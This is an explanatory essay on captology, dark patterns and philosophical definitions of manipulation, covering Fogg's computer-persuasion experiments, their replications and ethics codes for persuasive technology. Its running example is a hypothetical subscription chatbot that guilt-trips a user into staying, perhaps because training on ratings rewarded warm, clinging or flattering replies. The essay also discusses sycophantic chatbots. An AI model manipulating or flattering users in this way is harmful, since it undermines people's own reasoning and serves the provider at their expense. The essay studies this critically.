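# Captology, Dark Patterns and the Study of Manipulation by AI

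## What persuasion, manipulation and deception mean

Captology is the study of computers as persuasive technology, meaning interactive systems that people make, distribute or adopt to change what others think or do. The Stanford researcher B. J. Fogg founded it in the 1990s. From 2010 designers and academics began to catalogue dark patterns, interface designs that steer, deceive or pressure users into choices that serve the provider at the user's expense, and regulators later acted against companies that used them. Researchers in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping AI systems from doing harm, took up manipulation later because they worried that the usual ways of training a chatbot might reward it, and that a model skilled at it would be dangerous.

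Captology and much of the work on dark patterns belong to human-computer interaction research, which studies how people use computers and how design changes what they do. Researchers in this field observe and interview users, and run experiments in which different groups see different versions of a screen. AI safety researchers use other methods, and the two groups sometimes use the same word to mean different things.

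### The vocabulary

Persuasion is any attempt to change what someone thinks, feels or does. A charity's poster and a child's request for ice cream are both persuasion. Fogg adopted a similarly broad definition, and *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, uses this one. Many philosophers reserve the word for reasoned argument, which they contrast with manipulation. A clearer name for reasoned argument is rational persuasion, which means offering facts, reasons and evidence for the other person to weigh. A dentist does this when she shows a patient the X-ray and explains what will happen to the tooth.

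Coercion removes a person's acceptable alternatives, as when an employer tells staff to work on Sunday or lose their jobs. The staff understand their situation and reason correctly when they decide to come in.

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use the word "nudge" for a subtle, non-coercive change to the way a choice is laid out, meant to help people choose better. A cafeteria manager who puts the fruit at eye level is nudging. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) finds no consensus on whether nudges manipulate. Defenders point out that some food has to go at eye level. The entry replies that some influence is unavoidable, but this does not excuse every deliberate use of it. A passenger on a packed subway train is bound to bump into people, but that does not justify deliberately shoving a rival for a job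 out of the closing doors. The opposite of a helpful nudge is called "sludge", a deliberate effort to make an action harder than it needs to be so that fewer people take it.

Deception is deliberately causing someone to hold a false belief. A car dealer who winds back the mileage counter deceives the buyer without lying, because a lie is an assertion and the dealer has asserted nothing.

Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or degrading a person's capacity to reason and decide. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, describes a couple who take turns choosing where to eat. When it is her turn, he sulks, hoping she will give way. He has not lied or threatened her, but he wants his preference to weigh more with her than they both agreed it should. Noggle and Akbulut and colleagues all count deception as one kind of manipulation, but the sulking example shows that there are others.

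Philosophers dispute the definition, and the dispute has practical consequences, because the rival accounts disagree about ordinary commercial conduct.

### One cancellation, two interfaces

Suppose Dana pays $12 a month for an app and wants to stop. In the first version, she goes to a web page where a large coloured button lets her keep her plan. The link to cancel is in small grey type at the bottom of a help article, three menus down, and leads to a form with several more screens.

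In the second version, the app has a chatbot instead of a page to search. When Dana types that she wants to cancel, the chatbot pleads with her to stay, saying that it has loved getting to know her, that it will be lonely without her, and that it hopes she will not give up on everything they have built together.

The chatbot is a large language model with some instructions from the company attached. A large language model is a program that takes text, assigns a probability to each possible next fragment, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Its output depends on billions of numbers, which developers set by running the program over a very large body of writing and adjusting the numbers to improve its predictions. At that stage the model only continues text, so it may follow a question with another question instead of an answer.

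To turn a language model into an assistant, developers train it further, often on human ratings. People read two replies to the same message and mark the one they prefer. A second model learns from these choices to score any reply, so that the wider the gap between two scores, the more likely a rater is to prefer the higher-scoring reply. Developers then adjust the language model so that its replies score better. This rewards the raters' approval, so a reply that is false or bad for the reader scores lower for it only if the raters notice.

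Dana's plea may therefore have come from an instruction, written by someone at the company, to talk customers out of leaving. If nobody wrote one, the plea may have come from training that favoured warm, clinging replies.

### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum hold that manipulation is hidden influence, which the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. The idea is attractive because someone can allow for a salesman's motives when she decides only if she knows about them. It also fits the biases that psychologists have documented. According to some evidence, patients are more willing to have an operation when they hear that 90% survive than when they hear that 10% die, and few of them would suspect that the wording had influenced them.

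The standard counterexample is the open guilt trip. A father tells his grown-up daughter that he will spend the holiday alone again, and both know what he wants. Most people would call this manipulative, though nothing about it is hidden. Defenders of the account can reply that if the daughter can resist, she has acted for a bad reason, and if she cannot, her father has coerced her. Either way, she knows why she acted. The reply is consistent, but it means that guilt trips are not manipulation at all, which is a serious weakness in a definition of an everyday word.

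If influence must be hidden to count as manipulation, the web page manipulates Dana when she concludes that the app has no online cancellation, but not when she recognizes that the maze is deliberate and gives up in irritation. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, argues that the second result refutes this requirement, because victims of such designs are often fully aware of what is happening and are, in his view, still manipulated.

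The chatbot's plea is as open as the father's, so on its face it is not manipulation on this account. But something behind the plea may be hidden. Klenk asks whether what has to be hidden is the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism, or the way the message came into being. If the company chose the lonely tone because tests showed that it kept the most subscribers, that selection is hidden from Dana. Until Klenk's question is answered, we can't say firmly whether she was manipulated on this account.

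He also has a moral objection. If exposing manipulation ends it, the natural remedy is to train users to spot it, which moves the burden from the company to Dana.

### Influence that bypasses or subverts reason

A second family of accounts focuses on what the influence does to the target's thinking, whether or not she can see it. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, calls this the Bypass or Subvert View and suggests that if philosophers have a dominant view of manipulation, it is this one. He describes a person's rational capacities as her abilities to revise beliefs by the rules of logic, weigh options against her own values, adjust to new information, and act on her conclusions. Influence bypasses these capacities when it produces behaviour without engaging them, as subliminal advertising would if it worked the way it is popularly believed to. Influence subverts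 them when it engages them but makes them work badly, as when officials frighten the public before proposing a security law.

Gorin thinks the view is false. In his strongest counterexample, Jacques believes that life is worth living only if God exists. His cousin James, who stands to inherit, brings him the most powerful arguments for atheism he can find. Jacques reflects on them, accepts them and kills himself. James has not clouded Jacques's judgement or exploited a bias, and Jacques reasoned properly given what he believed. It still seems right that James manipulated him. Gorin concludes that a person can manipulate another using only good reasons and sound arguments. A defender of the view might reply that Jacques had no good reason to die, whatever he believed, so his reasoning did fail in a wider sense. Gorin considers this reply and does not accept it.

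The view may also be too broad. Graphic photographs of diseased lungs work by disgusting smokers and may tell them nothing new, yet they are not obviously manipulative. Klenk adds the example of testimony, where people accept much of what a credible source tells them without consciously checking it, but have not been manipulated.

*Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) distinguishes changing a person's state of mind from changing her situation, which complicates applying the view to the buried button. The page seems to change Dana's situation. If she decides that $12 is not worth half an hour of her evening, she has reasoned well about a bad set of options, and the design is sludge but not manipulation. But Gorin's list includes the capacity to act on one's own judgement. A page that tires or distracts Dana until she loses track of what she was doing interferes with that capacity, and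 a bright button placed where she would press "confirm" out of habit may not engage her reason at all. An investigator would have to find out which part of the design influenced what Dana did.

The chatbot is the easier case here. Its plea appeals to guilt, which has no bearing on whether the app is worth the money. Klenk gives a similar example of a case this view handles well, in which a generative AI system guilt-trips someone into a donation.

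### Faulty mental states

Noggle (1996) describes a manipulator as adjusting another person's "psychological levers", which are belief, desire and emotion. Each lever has ideal settings. Beliefs should be true, and a person should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what she thinks she has most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what is important in it. Someone acts manipulatively when he tries to move another person away from these ideals. He need not hide what he is doing, since she may know that he is playing on her feelings and give in anyway.

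The ideals are the influencer's own. Noggle models this on lying, since a liar asserts what he himself disbelieves, even if it turns out to be true. On this account, manipulation depends on the intention to lead someone astray, so a sincere racist who stirs up fear of a minority does not manipulate, although Noggle allows that he may be doing something worse. One advantage is that a person can tell whether he is manipulating someone. Outsiders seldom can, however, so Noggle doubts that blame or punishment would be of much use against strangers.

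Nagging is a counterexample to this account. A teenager who asks for a new phone every evening for a month need not give his parents a false belief or a misplaced emotion. He need not make them want something they think unwise either, since they may decide that a quiet house is worth the price of the phone. Noggle revised the account to deal with pressure in *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020), where he argues that pressure of this kind works only when the target acts against her own better judgement, which philosophers call akrasia. His 1996 paper had already counted temptation as manipulative for a similar reason, because it sets desire against judgement. Acting against one's judgement is a mistake, as is holding a false belief, so he now defines manipulation as trying to get someone to make a mistake. Nagging then counts if the teenager is trying to make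 his parents give in against their own judgement. Noggle defends this version at book length in *Manipulation* (2025), though his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry leaves open whether the claim about akrasia will convince people. Shlomo Cohen denies that any set of necessary and sufficient conditions captures manipulation. He and Noggle debate the subject in a special issue of a philosophy journal. In *Journal of Practical Ethics new content alert*, its editors, De Marco and Davies, promise four further commentaries in March 2027.

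A designer who hides the link so that Dana will think there isn't one intends her to form a false belief, and so manipulates her on either version of the account. It is also manipulation if the designer is counting on her to give up while still thinking that she ought to cancel. On the early version, this is because her desire would no longer match her judgement, and on the later one, because she would be making a mistake. Guilt about abandoning the chatbot seems plainly misplaced, provided the software has no feelings to hurt. If an employee wrote the instruction to plead and knew the guilt was unwarranted, the company clearly counts as manipulative on this account.

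Klenk points out that AI systems are generally thought to lack intentions, so a definition of manipulation that requires an intention to trick will miss cases that emerge from a system's automated behaviour. Web pages already had a milder form of this problem. Some software shows different designs to different visitors and automatically adopts whichever performs best. A site owner who asked only for fewer cancellations could end up with a cancel button that is hard to find, even though no one chose to hide it.

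One can drop the requirement of intent, or keep it and accept that machines do not manipulate. Some philosophers say that machines manipulate in a looser sense. Others ask whether the people who built the system took enough care to keep it from influencing users in this way. Definitions written for AI systems have had to choose among these options. The question about care seems the most useful in Dana's case, because it leaves someone answerable for the plea even if no one intended it.

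Dana's two cancellations also differ in a practical way. The web page can be the same for every visitor, and an investigator can photograph it, count its screens and compare it with a plainer one. The chatbot writes a new reply each time and can draw on whatever Dana has told it. Researchers and regulators developed their definitions, catalogues, measurements and legal rules largely with web pages in mind, so some may not work for the chatbot.

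## Fogg's experiments and definitions, 1996 to 1998

The oldest of these definitions come from Fogg's doctoral work at Stanford. Fogg recalls in *Stanford*, a page on his website, that he was living in the south of France and reading Aristotle's *Rhetoric* when it occurred to him that computers would one day do everything the book described. He went to Stanford to investigate. His advisers were the computer scientist Terry Winograd, the psychologist Philip Zimbardo, and Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves, who studied how people respond to media.

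Fogg took his method from Nass and Reeves, who would start with a known finding about how two people behave towards each other, replace one of the people with a computer, and run the experiment again. They were testing the thesis that people apply social rules such as politeness and reciprocity to computers, which is known as Computers Are Social Actors. It is part of a wider theory about media that Reeves and Nass (1996) set out in *The Media Equation*. The book begins with preschool children looking at a bag of popcorn on a television screen. Many of the children thought that the popcorn would spill if someone turned the set upside down. Reeves and Nass argued that adults do something similar when they treat machines as if they were people.

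Fogg used this method to find out whether computers could change what people think and do. He made up the word "captology" from the initials of "computers as persuasive technologies" and introduced it at CHI 97, the 1997 meeting of a large conference on human-computer interaction. In *Captology* (Fogg, 1997), he invited researchers to a discussion group at the conference. His examples of what they might design were benign, such as a CD-ROM to get children to eat vegetables and a pocket organiser to help students manage their money. He later wrote that the discussion suffered because the group lacked definitions, and he published a set the next year. In 1998 he also founded Stanford's Persuasive Technology Lab, which he renamed the Behavior Design Lab in 2011.

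### Inherited intent

In *Persuasive Computers*, Fogg (1998) defines persuasion as an attempt to shape, reinforce or change what people do, feel or think. An attempt requires an intention, so a rainstorm that leads people to buy umbrellas does not persuade them. Fogg adds that the storm might count as a persuasive tactic if an umbrella manufacturer could make it rain.

In Fogg's view machines have no intentions either. A computer is a persuasive technology only if someone creates it, distributes it or adopts it in order to change attitudes or behaviour. The machine then inherits that person's intent, and Fogg names three kinds according to where the intent comes from:

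- Endogenous intent comes from the people who make the product. The designers of the Health Hero video games wanted children to develop healthy habits.
- Exogenous intent comes from someone who gives the product to another person, like a mother who hands her son an electronic organiser in the hope that he will become tidier.
- Autogenous intent comes from the user. Someone who buys a calorie counter to change her own eating is using it to persuade herself.

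A device can inherit intent from several people. Fogg imagines an office recycling bin that thanks employees for each piece of paper, which would inherit intent from both its designers and the managers who installed it. He admits that guessing other people's intentions is tricky. He advises researchers to start with endogenous intent, because the designers have built the persuasive technique into the product, where researchers can study it.

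The definition works well for Dana's chatbot if an employee told it to talk customers out of leaving. The plea then inherits the company's intent and counts as persuasion. If the plea came out of training instead, the definition gives an awkward answer. The plea may keep Dana subscribed, but it is closer to the rainstorm because nobody set out to change her mind with it. One could reply that a company distributes the chatbot with intent to persuade once it sees the pleading and leaves it in place because fewer customers cancel. That seems right, but it doesn't cover a company that never checked what its chatbot does.

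### Tools, media and social actors

Fogg also sorted computers by what they do for their users, in a scheme he called the functional triad. A computer works as a tool when it lets people do new things or do things more easily. His example is a heart-rate monitor that sounds an alarm when the wearer's pulse leaves a chosen range. Tools can persuade by reducing effort, making a task seem achievable or supplying information.

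A computer works as a medium when it provides an experience. For example, at HIV Roulette, an exhibit in a San Francisco science museum, visitors could make imaginary choices about sex and see how those choices would affect their risk of infection.

A computer works as a social actor when it creates a relationship. For example, a character called HB guided children through a CD-ROM about fruit and vegetables, encouraged them to eat more of both, and praised them when they did. Fogg lists the features that lead people to respond to a computer socially. It may have animate characteristics, such as a body, a voice or apparent emotions. It may play a role that people associate with living things, such as coach, pet or assistant. It may also follow social conventions, such as greeting people, apologising and taking turns.

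On this list, a chatbot is clearly a social actor. It takes turns, greets people and apologises, companies market it as an assistant or a companion, and many chatbots can speak aloud. It is also a tool when it drafts a letter, and arguably a medium when it simulates a job interview so that someone can practise. Fogg expected most products to combine the three functions. They are hard to separate in a chatbot because the same system that gives the user information also praises and thanks her.

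Dana's web page belongs to a different category of the triad, because it is a tool. Fogg thought that tools persuade by lowering barriers, but the designer of this page added a barrier.

Fogg described the three functions as basic ways people respond to computers and said they were more than metaphors. Experiments can therefore test whether people respond to a computer as a social actor, and he and Nass had already run some.

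### Repaying a computer for its help

Psychologists and anthropologists describe a rule, found in every culture, that people should help those who help them. Fogg and Nass (1997), in *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, tested whether people would follow it with a machine. They gave 76 participants two tasks that seemed unrelated. In the first, a computer appeared to search the web for information the participant needed. Half got very useful information and half got mediocre information.

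In the second task, a computer asked participants for help with a colour palette it was supposedly building to match human perception. They could do as many colour comparisons for it as they liked. Half the participants did this on the computer they had already used, and the others moved to an identical one.

This produced four groups of 19. Fogg and Nass were most interested in the two groups that had received useful information, because those groups differed only in whether the computer asking for help was the one that had provided the information.

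| After useful help | Same computer | Identical but different computer |
|---|---|---|
| Colour comparisons completed | 11.0 | 5.9 |
| Seconds spent | 104.4 | 60.3 |
| Correct answers | 4.47 | 3.19 |

People who stayed at the same computer also reported feeling happier. But after mediocre help, those who stayed made more mistakes and felt worse than those who moved. Fogg and Nass called this retaliation. They give no figures for how many colours these two groups compared or how long they spent.

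The printed statistics can't all be right, although the averages look impressive. A t value shows how large the gap between two averages is, given how much people vary and how many took part. The p value is the probability of a gap at least that large if the treatment made no difference. For correct answers, Fogg and Nass print a t of 6.83 and mark it as p < .01. But with two groups of 19, a t that large means a p value below one in a million, and their table has a separate mark for anything below .001. For the number of comparisons, they print a t of 14.60, which would mean that the two groups hardly overlapped. In their analysis of all four groups, they report 2 and 74 degrees of freedom. Those numbers depend only on the design and the number of participants, and this design should give 1 and 72.

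The table may show F values, which for two groups are the squares of t. This would fit the table's significance marks if the tests were one-sided, but it would not fit all of the retaliation results. The effect may still be real, but because of the mistake, a reader can't tell from the paper how reliable the difference is.

Later attempts were less successful. In *I'd Like to Introduce You to My Desktop*, Gerritsen, Gagnon and colleagues (2012) had students play a survival game with a computer that gave either good or useless advice, then let them rank colours for it. The helpful computer received no more favours than the unhelpful one. The study was not an exact repeat, because every participant stayed at one machine and so could not treat a second computer as a stranger. The researchers also left out seven people who had done a very large number of favours. The remaining 54 still varied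 widely (mean 10.93 favours, standard deviation 11.48), so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. This spread also makes the low variation within groups implied by a t of 14.60 harder to believe.

Büttner, Gutzmann and colleagues (2023), in *Would You Help Me Voluntarily for the Next Two Years?*, tested a sales technique in which the persuader makes an extreme request, expects a refusal, and then asks for something smaller. Psychologists explain the technique by reciprocity, with the other person granting the smaller request in return for the apparent concession. A talking robot in a German shopping street asked passers-by to help foreign students for two hours a week for two years. If they refused, it asked them to help at a single event. Of the 53 people who heard the extreme request first, 41.5% agreed to one of the two requests, compared with 51.0% of the 49 who heard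 only the small one, a difference that was not statistically significant. Thirteen people accepted the two-year commitment, so the robot had fewer chances to follow a refusal with the smaller request.

These experiments differ too much from the original to refute its findings, but they do not support them either. The claim that people return favors to machines still depends heavily on one short paper with faulty statistics.

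### Flattery from a computer

Fogg and Nass (1997), in *Silicon sycophants*, tested whether flattery from a computer works when the person knows it is empty. Chiasson's master's thesis, *The Effects of the Media Equation on Children* (2004), describes the procedure. Forty-one undergraduates each played twelve rounds of a guessing game. In each round, the participant thought of an animal, and the computer asked yes-or-no questions and then guessed, usually wrongly. After a wrong guess, it asked the participant to suggest a question that would help it next time, and then commented on the suggestion.

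In the "sincere praise" condition, the experimenters told participants several times that the comments came from a comparison with hundreds of other players. They told a second group, which got the same kind of praise, that the comments were random and unrelated to what they typed, making the praise flattery. A third group got no praise, only an instruction to begin the next round. Everyone then completed a questionnaire, rating their feelings, the interaction and the computer on ten-point scales.

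The flattered players rated their own performance higher than the players who got no praise did. They also felt better, enjoyed the interaction more, thought more highly of the computer and were more willing to keep working with it. The sincerely praised players gave similar answers.

Nass retold the experiment years later in *Why I Study Computers to Uncover Social Strategies*, the introduction to his book *The Man Who Lied to His Laptop*. He writes that the computer called people's contributions "clever" and "ingenious", and that the flattered participants all denied paying attention to its comments. One added that only an idiot would be influenced by them. Nass's account differs from Chiasson's in several details, including who had to guess the animal and whether the players were undergraduates or graduate students, so his anecdotes deserve some caution.

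With about 14 people in each group, the study gives reasonable evidence that flattery worked better than no praise, but much weaker evidence that it worked as well as sincere praise, because groups that small often show no difference even when there is one. The experiment also had no human flatterer, so Fogg and Nass compared their results with earlier psychology research to conclude that flattery from computers has the same general effects as flattery from humans. Cheng, Lee and colleagues have since tested flattering chatbots on far more people, in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026).

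The result is a difficult case for the view that manipulation must be hidden. The experimenters had told the flattered players that the praise meant nothing, but if Nass is right about the players' denials, they did not notice its effect on them. Whether this flattery counts as manipulation therefore depends on the answer to Klenk's question about exactly what has to be hidden. The result also suggests that telling users how a chatbot produces its compliments may not be enough to protect them.

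### Two rules for measuring persuasion

The flattery study relied entirely on questionnaires. A year later, in a 1998 paper, Fogg advised against this and recommended that captology prefer changes in behaviour to changes in attitude as its test of persuasion. He gives three reasons. Behaviour is thought to be harder to change, so it is a more demanding test. It matters more to people who care about practical results, such as whether a patient takes her medicine. And researchers can observe it directly, whereas they can learn about attitudes only by asking.

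The reciprocity experiment meets this standard because Fogg and Nass counted colour comparisons. The standard is a good one, particularly if people are as bad at noticing influence as the flattered players seem to have been. But behaviour shows only that influence worked. If Dana keeps her subscription, an investigator cannot tell from that alone whether the chatbot gave her a good reason or made her feel guilty, and most accounts of manipulation depend on the difference.

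Fogg's other rule was to avoid comparing computers with other media. If a study found that a certain program persuaded people better than a certain video, he argued, the result would hold only for that program and that video, because the two differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered. He thought such studies had produced no useful theory. He recommended that researchers instead vary one feature of a computer and hold the rest constant, as he and Nass did when they changed only which machine asked for help.

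Under this rule, an experimenter studying Dana's case would not compare the chatbot with the web page, because the two differ in wording, length, effort and much else. The experimenter would learn more by giving some customers a chatbot that pleads and others the same chatbot without the plea. The broader comparison can still be useful in practice. If a company has replaced one with the other, a regulator can use it to find out whether fewer people now manage to cancel, though not why.

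### Do people treat computers as people?

The social-actor part of captology depends on a thesis that Reeves and Nass put forward in a strong form. They argue that people evolved quick, automatic reactions to social behaviour because, for most of human history, anything that behaved socially was alive and usually human. In their view, a few decades of computing have not changed those reactions. If they are right, everyone should respond socially to computers, regardless of experience.

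One objection is that people are really responding to the programmer. Reeves and Nass replied that participants said they had not thought about a programmer, and that people treated two computers as separate individuals even when they believed one person had programmed both. Participants' reports of their own thoughts are poor evidence here, since the thesis holds that these reactions are unconscious. A further experiment is more persuasive. According to Chiasson, all participants used the same tutoring software, but the researchers spoke to some about "the computer" and to others about "the programmer". Those who heard about the computer found it friendlier and more effective.

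Fogg's idea of inherited intent places the intent in the people behind the product. But if users respond to the machine itself, they may not be thinking of those people at all, and so may not allow for their motives as they would for a salesman's.

Most of these experiments also had no human partner for comparison, so they show that people like a helpful computer or return its help, but not that they treat it as they would treat a person. Shechtman and Horowitz added that comparison in *Media Inequality in Conversation* (2003). They had 130 students discuss by text which items would be most useful to someone stranded in a desert. Every student received replies from the same script, but the researchers told some that their partner was a computer program and others that it was a student in the next room. This design also satisfies Fogg's rule about comparisons, since only the students' belief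 about their partner varied.

Students who thought they were talking to a person wrote longer comments (34.9 words against 27.9) and spent more time on them than students who thought they were talking to a program. Shechtman and Horowitz also counted remarks that had to do with the relationship, such as compliments, personal disclosures, commands, requests for advice and sarcasm. Students made an average of 11.9 such remarks to a supposed person and 2.8 to a supposed program. When the script used bossy language, assertive students became hostile, but only if they thought it came from a person.

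This is strong evidence against the claim that people treat computers just as they treat people, at least in conversation. A weaker version of the claim could still be true, since the students did make some relationship remarks to the program. Shechtman and Horowitz suggest that these remarks may reflect unthinking habit, the ordinary use of language or a kind of play. The students also rated both partners as equally expert, so a person may take a program's advice seriously without having much of a relationship with it.

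Results with children are mixed. Chiasson tested praise, politeness and team membership, and found little evidence that any of them affected children as the theory predicts. The children responded positively to the software whether or not it included the social element. The element may have had no effect, or the ratings may have been too high overall for an effect to show. An earlier study by Campanella-Bracken, which Chiasson summarises, compared children aged eight to ten who received either praise or neutral comments from a computer. Those who were praised liked the computer more, thought better of their own ability and remembered more of the story they had read.

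Heyselaar (2023) made the most direct challenge in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*. She repeated the 1994 politeness experiment that had launched this line of research. The experiment relies on people giving a kinder answer to someone who asks "How did I do?" than to a third party who asks about that person.

Heyselaar followed the original scripts closely. A desktop computer taught each participant 20 facts about American culture, gave a test, and then praised its own teaching. Participants rated it on 21 adjectives, such as "helpful" and "friendly", using a nine-point scale, either on the same computer or on an identical one next door. In 1994, with ten people in each group, the ratings had averaged 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other. Heyselaar tested 132 people, and the ratings averaged 5.7 on both.

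Heyselaar's sample was large enough to rule out a difference close to the original in size, but not a small one. She suggests that the effect depended on novelty. The participants in 1994 used computers every day, but mainly for email and word processing, and had rarely used one that seemed to behave socially. The first result may also have been a fluke or a large overestimate, which is common with groups of ten. Heyselaar mentions other explanations, including that her participants may have assumed the two computers shared data over a network, in which case they could have been polite to both.

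### From desktops to chatbots

The failed replication counts against the claim that everyone responds socially to computers automatically, regardless of experience. Without that claim, nobody can assume that an effect found on a 1990s desktop also holds for a chatbot. Companies and regulators that want to know whether people return a chatbot's favours have to test this with chatbots.

People may feel something in response to a chatbot even if they ignore a bare desktop computer. Both the original experimenters and Heyselaar deliberately removed social cues. Their computer had no voice or face, called itself "this computer", not "I", and expressed no emotion. Of the features on Fogg's list, it had little more than a tutor's role and turn-taking. A chatbot such as Dana's, which says that it will be lonely, has many of the others.

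Heyselaar expects people to stop responding socially to chatbots, as they have with desktop computers. She cites a study in which people talked to a chatbot for three weeks and found it less likeable and less intimate with each conversation. But her own experiment did not include a chatbot, so it can't show whether novelty or social cues matter more. If novelty is responsible for the social response, people who have used chatbots for years should respond less socially than newcomers to the same chatbot. If the cues are responsible, experience should matter much less, and the response could last as long as companies keep building chatbots that talk like people.

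A chatbot can change Dana's mind by giving her accurate information about what she would lose by cancelling, even if she regards it purely as a tool. But its appeal to guilt can work only if she feels, at least for a moment, that there is someone to let down.

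## Ethical rules for persuasive technology and its commercial spread, 1999 to 2018

When Fogg defined persuasive technology in 1998, he already expected people to misuse it. Alongside his benign examples, he listed four questionable technologies and noted who would gain and who would lose from each.

| Technology | Who gains | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| A slot machine that uses animation and a story to make gambling more compelling | Manufacturer and casinos | Gamblers (money, time) |
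| A system that records what employees do on the web | The company | Employees (privacy, trust) |
| A system that monitors whether restaurant staff wash their hands | Diners | Employees (privacy, trust) |
| An installer that seems to require registration, then sends personal information to the company | The company | Users (personal information) |

Fogg calls this analysis highly subjective. In most of the four cases a company gains money or information at an individual's expense, whereas he thinks his other examples would benefit everyone involved. Counting gains and losses can quickly flag problems, but it leaves out how the influence works. The installer is objectionable largely because it seems to require registration when it doesn't, yet its row would be the same if the company had openly demanded the information in exchange for the software. Dana's buried cancel link and her pleading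 chatbot would also have the same row, since in both cases the company keeps collecting $12 a month from her.

Fogg doubted that one code of ethics would suit everybody, though he thought every design should avoid deception, respect privacy and enhance personal freedom. He wanted researchers to act as watchdogs by identifying persuasive products and their techniques, studying their intended effects and side effects, and publishing the findings. If a product proved harmful, he thought researchers should take action or urge others to.

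### Motives, methods and outcomes

The next year, two researchers at Fogg's lab, Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander (1999), published more detailed rules in *Toward an Ethics of Persuasive Technology*. They judge an act of persuasion by its motives, methods and outcomes.

"Toward an Ethics of Persuasive Technology" separates motive from intent. Suppose three people each try to persuade a stranger to eat more fruit and vegetables. One wants the stranger to be healthier, another wants more income for the family farm, and the third hopes the stranger will eat a bad piece of fruit and get sick. Fogg's idea of inherited intent does not distinguish them, because all three intend the same change in behaviour. A good motive also does not excuse a bad method, such as frightening the stranger with exaggerated warnings.

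Designers are responsible for the harm they intend and for any harm they could reasonably have predicted. If the stranger dies of a rare allergy to kumquats, the persuader is not responsible, but he would be if the allergy were common. The machine is never to blame because it has no intentions. When a slot machine entices people to gamble away their savings, its makers, the casino that bought it and the gamblers themselves are responsible.

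Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander turn this framework into eight principles:

1. The intended outcome must be one that would be ethical without the technology.
2. The motive must be one that would be acceptable behind ordinary persuasion.
3. Creators must take responsibility for all reasonably predictable outcomes.
4. Creators must respect users' privacy at least as much as their own.
5. Any design that passes personal information to a third party needs close scrutiny.
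6. Creators should disclose their motives, methods and intended outcomes, unless this would significantly undermine an otherwise ethical goal.
7. The technology must not misinform people in order to persuade them.
8. Creators should never try to persuade people of something that they would not consent to be persuaded of themselves. This is the "golden rule".

They describe the principles as risk factors. Breaking one calls for a closer look at the design, and each further breach makes it more likely that the design is unethical.

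The third principle covers unintended influence, which Fogg's definition had trouble with. One of Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander's examples is an artificial baby that cries like a real one, to discourage teenagers from becoming parents. It might cry the night before a student's college entrance test, or the student might enjoy caring for it and want a real baby. The designers intended neither outcome, but under the principle they should test the doll with users, foresee such problems and perhaps add an off switch. By the same reasoning, a company that never checked what its chatbot tells departing customers could be responsible for the chatbot's pleading if ordinary testing would have revealed it. However, the framework is meant for technologies built to persuade, so it would have to be extended somewhat to cover a chatbot built to answer questions about bills.

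### Testing the principles

Every year the lab asked students for "dark side" designs, imaginary products with troubling ethical implications. My Secret Pal is a toy that tells a child its secrets. The child confides in return, and her parents can later search a record of what she said, supposedly to take better care of her. The Missionary is a glowing necklace that new converts to a religion have to recharge regularly at a place of worship. If they don't, its signal to a central computer fades and missionaries visit them to restore their faith.

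My Secret Pal exposes a weakness in the disclosure principle. Taking better care of a child sounds like an ethical goal, and telling her about the recording would ruin the plan, so the exception seems to permit the secrecy. Other principles still count against the toy, because it passes secrets to a third party and few designers would want to lose their own secrets this way, but the disclosure principle itself does not protect the child. Its exception applies when a method depends on concealment, and the hidden-influence account holds that concealment is what makes influence manipulative. The exception also lets designers judge whether their own goals are good enough.

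The accuracy principle has no such exception. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander imagine a bathroom scale that understates a teenage girl's weight to lower her risk of an eating disorder. They reject it because she may discover the truth and stop trusting the scale, and perhaps all persuasive technology. This concern about lost trust seems too narrow, since the scale would deceive her about her own body even if nobody ever found out.

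The privacy principles mainly cover information that leaves the device. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander call a sink that scolds a child for leaving the water running a "little sister", and one that tells a restaurant manager whether the staff washed their hands a "big brother". They consider little sisters less of a threat, but that is doubtful when the device itself does the persuading, because a chatbot could use what a user told it about her loneliness to keep her subscribed without sharing it outside the company.

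The golden rule can be too lenient, because designers may consent to something that their users would not. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander admit in a footnote that designers who care little about their own privacy may not protect other people's. The rule can also be too strict. In their example, a father who smokes a pack a day designs something to persuade his teenage son to quit, although he would not consent to such persuasion himself. They answer that a design that breaks one principle is not necessarily unethical.

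They defend the rule with John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose rules without knowing who they will be in society. But someone behind the veil does not know her own tastes either, so she would want protection from designers whose tastes differ from hers. Rawls's argument therefore supports a stricter rule than theirs.

The philosopher Andreas Spahn looked for a standard that depends less on the designer's conscience. He turned to discourse ethics, a theory Jürgen Habermas helped develop, which holds that a rule is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it in free discussion. The theory also sets conditions for honest communication, such as saying what one believes to be true. In *Trust, Discourse Ethics, and Persuasive Technology*, Nickel and Spahn use it to distinguish symmetrical from asymmetrical communication, roughly a conversation between equals from an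 attempt by one side to influence the other. They also distinguish trust in a device from trust in the people who design and deploy it.

Linder objects in *Are persuasive technologies really able to communicate?* that discourse ethics suits only a few persuasive strategies, because most of these technologies don't offer reasons. A wristband that buzzes when its wearer sits too long, for example, doesn't tell him why he should stand up. Spahn could answer that the standard is useful because it shows what such devices lack. The objection is weaker for chatbots, because a user can ask a chatbot why she should stay, and it makes sense to check whether the reasons it gives are true.

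### Models for designers

Fogg presented a practical method for changing behaviour in *A behavior model for persuasive design* (2009). In this model, a person does something only when she has enough motivation, the ability to do it and a trigger, all at the same moment. Fogg later renamed the trigger a prompt and shortened the model to B = MAP, for behaviour, motivation, ability and prompt.

*Systemic Digital Exploitation and Counteractive Persuasive Technologies* describes motivation, ability and prompts in more detail. Motivation comes from pleasure and pain, hope and fear, or social acceptance and rejection. Ability mostly means simplicity, which depends on whatever the person has least of at that moment, such as time, money or mental energy. The right prompt depends on what is missing. A "spark" adds motivation, a "facilitator" makes the action easier, and a "signal" reminds someone who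 is already willing and able.

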